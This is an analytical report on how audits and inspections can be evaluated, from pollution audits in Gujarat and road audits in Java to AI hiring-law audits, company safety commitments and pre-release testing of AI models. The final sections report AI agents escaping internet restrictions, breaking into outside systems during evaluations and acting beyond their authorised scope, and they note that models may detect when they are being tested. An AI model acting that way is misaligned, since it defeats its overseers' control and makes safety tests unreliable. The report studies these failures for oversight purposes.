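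The average effect of a random inspection may differ from the effect of one that an agency would choose to make. The same three researchers later addressed this problem in a trial, which the philanthropic funder Arnold Ventures describes in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. The trial covered a federal programme that sends inspectors to the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, particularly those with injury rates two to four times the national average. If a lottery picks which of these workplaces to inspect, the inspected ones are no more dangerous than the rest, and the estimate applies to the places an agency most wants to inspect.

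### Road-building in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, used audits to study theft from public works in 608 villages in East and Central Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's development audit agency. In 283 of the villages, officials were told after they had won the money, but before building began, that they would certainly be audited. Olken assigned the audits by subdistrict instead of by village because officials might have heard about an audit in a neighbouring village and taken it as a warning.

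After construction, engineers dug ten 40 cm square holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost in building, so he had four short test roads built under supervision to measure how much is lost without theft.

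In villages with the ordinary chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. This difference of 8.5 percentage points is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). When culverts, retaining walls and other small works are included, the difference is 9.1 points and statistically significant. One version of the analysis gives only 4.8 points for roads alone, mainly because it in effect drops areas where every village in the sample had an audit or none did. Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight points, or about 30%.

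The engineers took their samples before the final round of audits, and villages that had already been audited during construction did not differ significantly from those still waiting for their first audit. Officials were apparently responding to the prospect of an audit rather than to anything the auditors told them to fix.

The auditors' own reports would have made the policy look worse, because they recorded problems in 90% of the villages. But most findings concerned procedure, such as a badly kept expenditure ledger (50% of villages) or a failure to follow the rules for buying materials (38%). Such lapses are suspicious but do not prove theft, and Olken thinks this is one reason almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. The greater threat was public embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings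 aloud at a village meeting. Where the village head faced an election within two years, missing spending in the audited villages was only about 6%.

Officials in audited villages also shifted to favours the auditors did not check, giving more of the project's jobs to their own relatives. They may have done so partly because they trusted relatives to work well.

In a second experiment in the same villages, Olken tried to strengthen monitoring by residents. He had hundreds of invitations sent out for the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the average reduction in missing spending was small and could have been due to chance. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that the residents' monitoring had a large effect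 in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. They argue that people stop monitoring when they expect professionals to do it. If they are right, Olken's average effect for audits understates what audits do when nobody else is monitoring, because about two thirds of his villages had received the invitations.

### More inspections in Gujarat, but little less pollution

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging result from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. Working with the researchers, the state's environmental regulator doubled its inspection rate at a random group of plants and also assigned the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL. An earlier version of the paper reports that plants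 in this group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards.

The regulator found more violations at these plants mainly because it inspected them more often, so the rise in citations gave the false impression that pollution was getting much worse.

Duflo and colleagues blame the small effect on poor targeting. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it expects to be dirtiest. According to the published abstract, these may receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants receive fewer than one. The extra inspections went to plants at random, so most of the plants visited were not extreme polluters, and the regulator seldom punishes moderate violations severely. In its records, readings less than 1.5 times the limit led to a closure notice or loss of electricity in under 10% of cases,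 compared with more than 70% for readings over ten times the limit. A visit to a moderately dirty plant therefore usually ended in a letter or a citation. In the 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection.

They then used the experiment to estimate a model of how plants and the regulator behave. In simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody randomised the regulator's own choices. But it shows why a government should not abolish inspections just because random ones have a small effect.

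The raw inspection records from the same programme would probably make inspection look harmful, because the regulator visits the plants it suspects. The experiment removes that error, but it measures only the effect of adding visits without using what the regulator knows.

Random inspections reduced injuries in California, so random selection cannot fully explain the weak result in Gujarat. The leniency towards moderate violations is probably just as important. A regime that punished them more heavily might achieve more with the same inspections.

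### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments often leave checking to private auditors whom the audited firm hires. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of this kind. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to it. Under the old system, plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant in the sample, a textile factory, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

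The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants in the reformed group instead of letting the plants choose, so a reputation for leniency no longer brought auditors business. Auditors received the same fee from a central pool whatever they reported. In the first year, the fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a modest profit.

The researchers also introduced back-checks, in which engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. In the second year the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

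Each part of the reform would have been weaker alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could still have invented readings if there were no back-checks. Even with back-checks, lenient auditors would still have attracted clients if auditors had not been randomly assigned.

Back-checks in the comparison group showed that auditors under the old system often misreported pollution. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit. They placed 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. In the back-checks, 59% of these plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

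The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups at the same time also wrote more accurate reports for the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come from better auditors taking the reformed work. Some false reporting continued after the reform. For particulate matter, auditors still put 39% of reformed plants in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

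About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. The table compares these measurements with what the auditors had reported over the previous two years. Average pollution is in standard deviations from the back-check mean, and a lower number means a cleaner plant. The figures for the reformed group are the old system's average plus the reform's estimated effect.

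| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 83% | 68% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the final survey | 57% | 60% |
| Average pollution, according to auditors | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| Average pollution, according to the final survey | 0.08 | −0.14 |

The reform reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, but an analyst who had only the audit reports would conclude that it made plants dirtier and less compliant. The analyst would make this error even though there was no selection in who received the reform.

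The share of readings within the limit rose by about three percentage points, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to shut down and which mostly stayed above the limit even after improving. A yes-or-no count of compliance therefore missed most of the benefit. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had poor records and other samples from them were also high.

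Selection could still have biased the results after plants were randomly assigned, because about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year even though audits were compulsory. Among the plants that did, the reform's effect on emissions was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that especially dirty plants under the old system avoided the audits. They found the full effect because they took samples from plants in both groups, including those that had not filed a report.

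The experiment cannot separate the effects of each part of the reform, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. There is some evidence that accuracy pay contributed. The pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. But that timing was not randomised, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

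### Income that others report

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and exempted the other half from audits. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the tax authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. Third parties report about 95% of all income, so overall evasion is roughly 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37%, or 2.1%.

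A compliance rate of about 98% is weak evidence that Danish taxpayers are honest, because when they could hide income from the tax authority, they hid a good deal of it. According to a summary by the NBER, an American economic research organisation, the researchers attribute the low overall rate of evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

That conclusion rests partly on a non-randomised comparison. People who earn a lot of self-reported income, such as business owners, may differ from employees in their willingness to evade, and some may have chosen self-employment because it makes evasion easier. The gap between 0.3% and 37% is probably too large for these differences to explain fully.

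The randomised parts of the experiment show that the chance of detection matters for income that only the taxpayer reports. Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited reported substantially more of this income the following year. But an audit might also teach people the rules, which would raise reported income even among those who never meant to cheat. The letters are better evidence of deterrence. They also raised self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the stated chance of an audit was higher.

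The experiment could not measure the effect of third-party reporting, because everyone in the sample was subject to it. Wages were already checked against employers' reports every year, so more audits of wages would have found almost nothing, and an evaluator might have wrongly concluded that checking wages is pointless.

### Behaviour on watched and unwatched days

In all of these experiments, the researchers compared different people, plants or villages. Researchers can also compare the same place when someone is measuring and when nobody is. Some American air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a schedule that polluters can know in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) uses satellite data to measure air quality over these monitors on the other five days. The schedule works much like a lottery because it falls on each day of the week in turn, so monitored days should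 not differ from the others in traffic or factory hours.

Air quality was significantly worse on the unmonitored days. Zou attributes this to polluters briefly cutting emissions on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the city risked breaching federal standards. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to an American Economic Association summary, the areas with the largest gaps tended to have wood product manufacturing and mining.

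Suppose pollution is monitored one day in six and averages 10 units on monitored days and 12 on the others. The official average is then 10, while the true average is (10 + 5 × 12) ÷ 6, or about 11.7. The gap of 2 units between monitored and other days may not equal the monitors' effect. If factories only move their dirtiest work from monitored days to the day after, they create a gap without changing total pollution. If they also install filters because of the monitors, the air improves on all six days, and the gap doesn't include that benefit. Measuring the total effect would require knowing how polluted the air would have been without monitors.

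Local authorities can also distort a record by choosing when to measure. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested whether monitors stop working on days when counties have forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. Tests of more than 1,300 monitors found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Innocent failures should not repeatedly coincide with pollution alerts.

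Volkswagen built this kind of response into its cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that some of the company's diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The emissions controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Because the same car behaved differently in the two settings, testing more cars in the laboratory, or choosing them at random, would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered it by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Tests of AI models face a similar difficulty when a model can detect that it is being tested.

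Emissions tests led Volkswagen to change how its cars ran during testing, but did little to reduce air pollution. The engineers' survey in Indonesia was harder to game because the villagers did not hear about it until the surveyors arrived.

### How far these results apply elsewhere

Employers in California, plants in Gujarat, villages in Java and Danish taxpayers had no legal right to turn inspectors away, but states asked to join an arms agreement can legally refuse inspections. A lottery among states that have agreed to inspections would give an unbiased estimate for those states only. In the invented population of 100 parties, it would detect the 5-point effect on joiners but miss the 25-point effect that verification would have on the others. This selection can occur even when refusal is illegal, since some of the dirtiest plants in Gujarat seem to have avoided the audits.

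These inspectors also had the backing of a government that could punish violations. In the year before the auditor experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the sample at least once. More truthful audits led the dirtiest plants to clean up because the regulator acted on such information. In a regime that does nothing about bad reports, the same reform might produce accurate audits without changing behaviour. An inspector who works for several governments may find a violation and then have to wait while they argue over it.

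Violations in these studies were common and easy to measure. More than 40% of pollution readings in Gujarat's comparison group were over the limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that inspection has halved violations, an experiment needs about 80 parties in each group if the violation rate starts at 40%, and about 4,700 if it starts at 1%. No arms treaty has 4,700 members, and there are far fewer leading AI developers than that, so a randomized experiment on AI audits would need to measure an outcome that occurs often.

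Olken could limit the influence of audited villages on unaudited ones by assigning whole subdistricts, because villages in different subdistricts had little contact. But rival states or companies watch one another closely, so randomly inspecting one and not its competitor might change the behaviour of both.

The experiments also covered short periods. Duflo and colleagues followed the auditor reform for two years and warn that the engineers doing back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. Officials who face an audit every year have more time to learn what auditors overlook, as the jobs for relatives in Java suggest.

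The evidence on auditors probably applies more widely than the evidence on plants. A regime too small for random assignment can still send a second, independent team to repeat some of the first team's measurements. Comparing the results shows how far to trust the compliance record, though not what the inspected party would have done without verification.

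## The record of AI developers on commitments, disclosures and required audits

In Gujarat, researchers could measure pollution even at plants that had filed no audit. The evidence on AI companies is more limited because most of it consists of documents the companies chose to publish. The value of these documents as evidence depends on who entered the arrangement, who wrote the rule and who would notice a breach, and the companies often influence all three.

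### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must post the results online and tell applicants about the software. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a very low ratio and still comply.

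For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits in late 2023 as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates. The study found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

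Nobody outside the companies knows how many of them had to post anything, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. An employer that has posted no audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law does not apply, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

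Another employer replied that it used such software elsewhere but, to comply, had stopped using it for New York jobs. The law probably changed this employer's behavior, but the employer then had no audit to post, so in a count of posted audits it looks the same as an employer that ignored the law.

### Why posted audits are not a sample of all tools

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8, which looks reassuring. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and took it down before their study began. They don't know why, and the employer may have stopped using the software.

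Employers with bad audit results have a good reason not to post them. A year of failing to post costs $547,500 at the highest daily rate. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a posted audit gives the plaintiff evidence.

Suppose 400 employers use covered software, and half of them have a ratio below 0.8. If 20% of those with good results post their audits and 1% of those with bad results do, the public sees 40 good audits and 2 bad ones, so 95% of the posted audits are good. If the law then halved the number of employers with bad results, the public would see 60 good audits and 1 bad one. The share of good results would rise from 50% to 75% among all employers, but only from 95% to 98% among posted audits.

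Gerchick et al. (2025) gathered 44 public reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, which shows more of what employers post but not what they withhold. Even a complete set of audits would not show whether the law had made any software fairer, because the much older federal rule of thumb already gave vendors a reason to aim for 0.8.

### How the city looked for violations

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know what software an employer uses or how much weight it carries. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never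 reached the department.

The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. The true share could be higher if some of the 17 were not real problems, or lower if the Comptroller's staff missed others.

Both reviews covered only companies that had already posted audits. Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a consultancy that offers help with such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 names from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications listing these employers. An employer that used covered software but posted no audit, the most obvious way to break the law, could not have been on the list.

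The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Without either step, little can be inferred about how employers behave from the department's lack of evidence. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had that power.

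### Scoring the White House commitments

Local Law 144 binds employers whether or not they agree to it, while the White House's AI commitments cover only companies that volunteered. Seven AI companies made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous uses, report what the models can do, and protect the models' weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy), but nobody was given the job of checking whether they did.

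Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

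Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect among the signatories. We cannot tell how large this effect is or whether signing changed anything without scores from before July 2023 or scores for companies that never signed.

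Companies could earn some points without changing their behaviour. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because half of them made no such models and received full marks automatically, while the other half averaged 84%. All 16 got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they all belonged to the same government consortium. All 16 also reported their models' capabilities, which helps to market the models.

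The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but its company scores are only consistent with 17%.) These scores may understate what companies do, because companies may withhold security details that could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did. Such reports would help, although companies have an interest in crediting their good behaviour to their promises.

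### Scoring the safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, eight of which have published no framework.

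*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. It used 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

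Even these low marks leave out the eight signatories that published no framework. If we count those eight as zeros, the median for all 20 signatories is 10.5%, down from 18%. A zero may be unfair to a company that manages its risks well without publishing how, but leaving these companies out makes the signatories as a group look better than they are.

The scores cover only what companies promise to do. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, despite committing in its framework to share such results. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further behind may find it easier to write ambitious documents because they face less pressure to carry them out. A promise to stop at some dangerous capability barely constrains a company that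 is nowhere near it. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to its framework.

An outside reviewer with access to a company could check what it does, but many of the commitments are too vague to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that grading them as written leaves much to interpretation. One remedy it discusses is for the company, or a firm it hires, to turn the commitments into specific controls before the review. That would make the review more consistent, but it would also let the company decide a second time how demanding its rules are.

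The Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues scored provides for an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would show that Anthropic had followed its own procedures, but not that the safeguards worked or that the company would not have adopted them without the commitment.

### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has placed obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. The European Commission also lists Anthropic as a signatory, and xAI for the safety and security chapter only. xAI called the rest of the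 code "overreach", according to TechInformed, which noted that no Chinese company was on the first list. Meta refused to sign. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, who said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

The scores above don't fit well with the idea that signing the code marks a careful company. Meta, which didn't sign, came fourth of 12 on its safety framework and was well above average on the White House commitments. Mistral signed, yet Stelling and colleagues list it among the companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul. The code screens for willingness to accept this particular package, including its rules on copyright. Signing also commits some companies to little, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies with no plans to build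 a model in the highest risk class may still sign the safety chapter.

Comparing signatories with non-signatories would not measure the effect of regulation either, because the Act binds both groups. A company that does not sign has to show compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. With less scrutiny, signatories could have the better compliance record even if both groups behaved identically. This distortion has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules.

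### When a company rewrites its own rule

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, and to pause development and deployment if those safeguards could not be ready in time. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version without the pledge to pause.

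Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous because the available tests could not settle whether models that came close had crossed them. Governments had moved slowly. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more capable models, and Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the strictest level of security against theft was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also argued that if it stopped while rivals continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

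The policy change affects how to read Anthropic's compliance record. Suppose the company one day releases a highly capable model that it cannot protect from theft by a foreign state. An auditor could have recorded a violation under the old policy but would not under the new one, because that level of security is now a recommendation to the whole industry rather than a commitment by the company.

Other developers have made similar changes with less publicity. The table gives examples from Stelling and colleagues and from Williams and Freund.

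| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (February and August 2025) | Outside teams would test its safeguards | It "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| Google DeepMind (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | A threshold for models that speed up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as the example | The same threshold with no figure |
| Google DeepMind (versions 2.0 and 3.0) | It will update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough | It may do so if it thinks this necessary |
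| Anthropic (versions 2.2 and 3.0) | Argue that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | No such commitment, and the remaining threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress |

xAI's case shows how much the timing can matter. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds. xAI had called the earlier text a draft, so it did not break a binding promise, and nobody outside the company knows whether Grok 4's results had anything to do with the change. But a reviewer who read only the final text would find no threshold that Grok 4 had crossed.

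Anthropic explained its change. It says it could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels so that compliance was easy, but decided against this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that change harder to notice, since the pledge to pause would have stayed in place while the safeguards needed to avoid a pause became trivial. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI and Google DeepMind published no comparable justification.

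The old policy may also have distorted what Anthropic reported. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to do so. Williams and Freund list this incentive as one of the company's own arguments for the change. A weaker obligation can produce more honest reports, so an increase in declared risks after February 2026 would not necessarily mean that the models had become more dangerous.

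### Did the old policy constrain Anthropic?

Anthropic says it developed filters that block dangerous content to meet its own policy's requirements on chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated them and related safeguards in May 2025. This is better evidence that the policy affected its behavior than a clean record would be, because it describes a specific change and connects it to the rule. But it is the company's own account of a policy it wrote for itself, and a company that volunteers for such a policy probably wanted good safeguards already. Internal records showing that managers delayed a release only because the policy required it would be much stronger evidence.

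Anthropic's policy may also have influenced its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If Anthropic's example caused this, comparing Anthropic with its rivals would understate the policy's effect, just as comparing treaty members with non-members understates a treaty's effect when non-members imitate members.

The pledge to pause is harder to assess because it was never tested. From its second version, the policy also included an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. A LessWrong commenter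 on Karnofsky's post objected that Anthropic employees had never told him that the policy depended on what other companies did. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

I think dropping a pledge to pause can reduce safety even if the developer would never have paused, because a pledge can discourage an action without ruling it out. If Anthropic had released a model in open breach of its pledge, it would have faced bad publicity and perhaps regulators.

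The commitments Anthropic kept in the rewrite are mostly ones it was already meeting. It still promises to maintain its current chemical and biological weapons safeguards, which it says it introduced at reasonable cost. This promise is useful because a company under commercial pressure might otherwise drop them. But a good record on these promises will partly reflect how Anthropic chose them.

Anthropic now also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress. It announced in its log of changes to the policy (2026) that it had achieved two of them by 2 April, about five weeks after publishing the new policy. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, so starting the projects was enough to meet it. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves, which will show more about its progress.

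California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Since each developer writes its own framework, the fines give it a reason to promise less. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal obligations, so its voluntary policy and its legal duties can now differ in depth.

### Whom the arrangements of 2026 select

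Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and could see breaches that would not appear in any published document. If these evaluators report more problems than anyone reports at other developers, the most likely reason is that nobody is looking as closely at the others. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, so a signatory's later good conduct could reflect what it already intended to do.

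Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Because it selects companies by size instead of willingness, it includes large developers that would never have volunteered. Some developers may improve their practices before the first audit, as governments may have done before accepting the IMF's payments rule, and a comparison that starts in 2028 would miss that part of the law's effect. The audits' reliability will also depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in Gujarat. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help keep out unqualified firms, but it does not stop a company from hiring the most lenient auditor on the list.

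## Tests of AI models and of the safeguards on deployed systems

Many of the promises in AI companies' safety frameworks are to test new models before release. Companies usually publish the results in a document called a system card. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can find unknown security flaws. Others measure propensity, meaning how often a model does something it shouldn't without being asked. Testers also try to get past the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A developer that reports clean results is claiming that the model will rarely cause serious harm of the kinds tested.

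A model can get a clean result without being safe, because developers choose which models to release, which tests to run and how much access to give outside testers. The model may also behave better in a test than in use.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It had become better at finishing difficult tasks, however, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying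 within limits.

A list of released models leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra and any model that a developer dropped without telling anyone. If developers release only models that pass, every model on the list will have passed, however good or bad the tests are.

The cancellation is better evidence that testing matters than a clean record would be, because OpenAI had planned a launch and called it off after poor results. The results may not have been the only reason. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that days earlier OpenAI had halted training and other tool-using work with its most capable models because an agent had got past its internet restrictions. Without that incident, the company might have released a model with the same scores. A pass mark that OpenAI had written down before the tests would help show whether the results alone would have stopped the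 launch.

Even if the tests alone stopped the release, they only separated a worse model from better ones. Testing makes a model safer when the developer finds the cause of a failure and corrects it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

Sorting models by test result is still useful. Suppose a developer builds ten models, five of them unsafe, and 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass its test. On average, 4.75 safe models and 1.5 unsafe ones pass, so the unsafe share falls from 50% to 24%. But suppose the developer then retests each failed model up to twice, making small changes that do not affect safety. If the results are independent, an unsafe model has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of eventually passing. The unsafe share of released models rises to about 40%,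 and the public still sees only passes. Readers could allow for this if developers reported how many times they had tested each model.

### The choice of tests and the tester's access

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, did well on the company's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was out of bounds. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

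The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a worse result from a different exercise. It simulated hard cybersecurity challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into software that other people install. AISI later reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. So Astra looks much safer than its predecessor on one test and more dangerous on the other, although both tests concern staying within the limits of a hacking exercise.

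Developers often write such tests after an accident. OpenAI built the planted-target test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic added similar tests after its models broke into outside systems during evaluations. It admits that its earlier pre-release checks gave no warning, and that it had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs of simulation and reality. These tests may catch a repeat of the same failure, but a good score is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, especially if the developer has trained the model against similar behaviour. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match its test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training.

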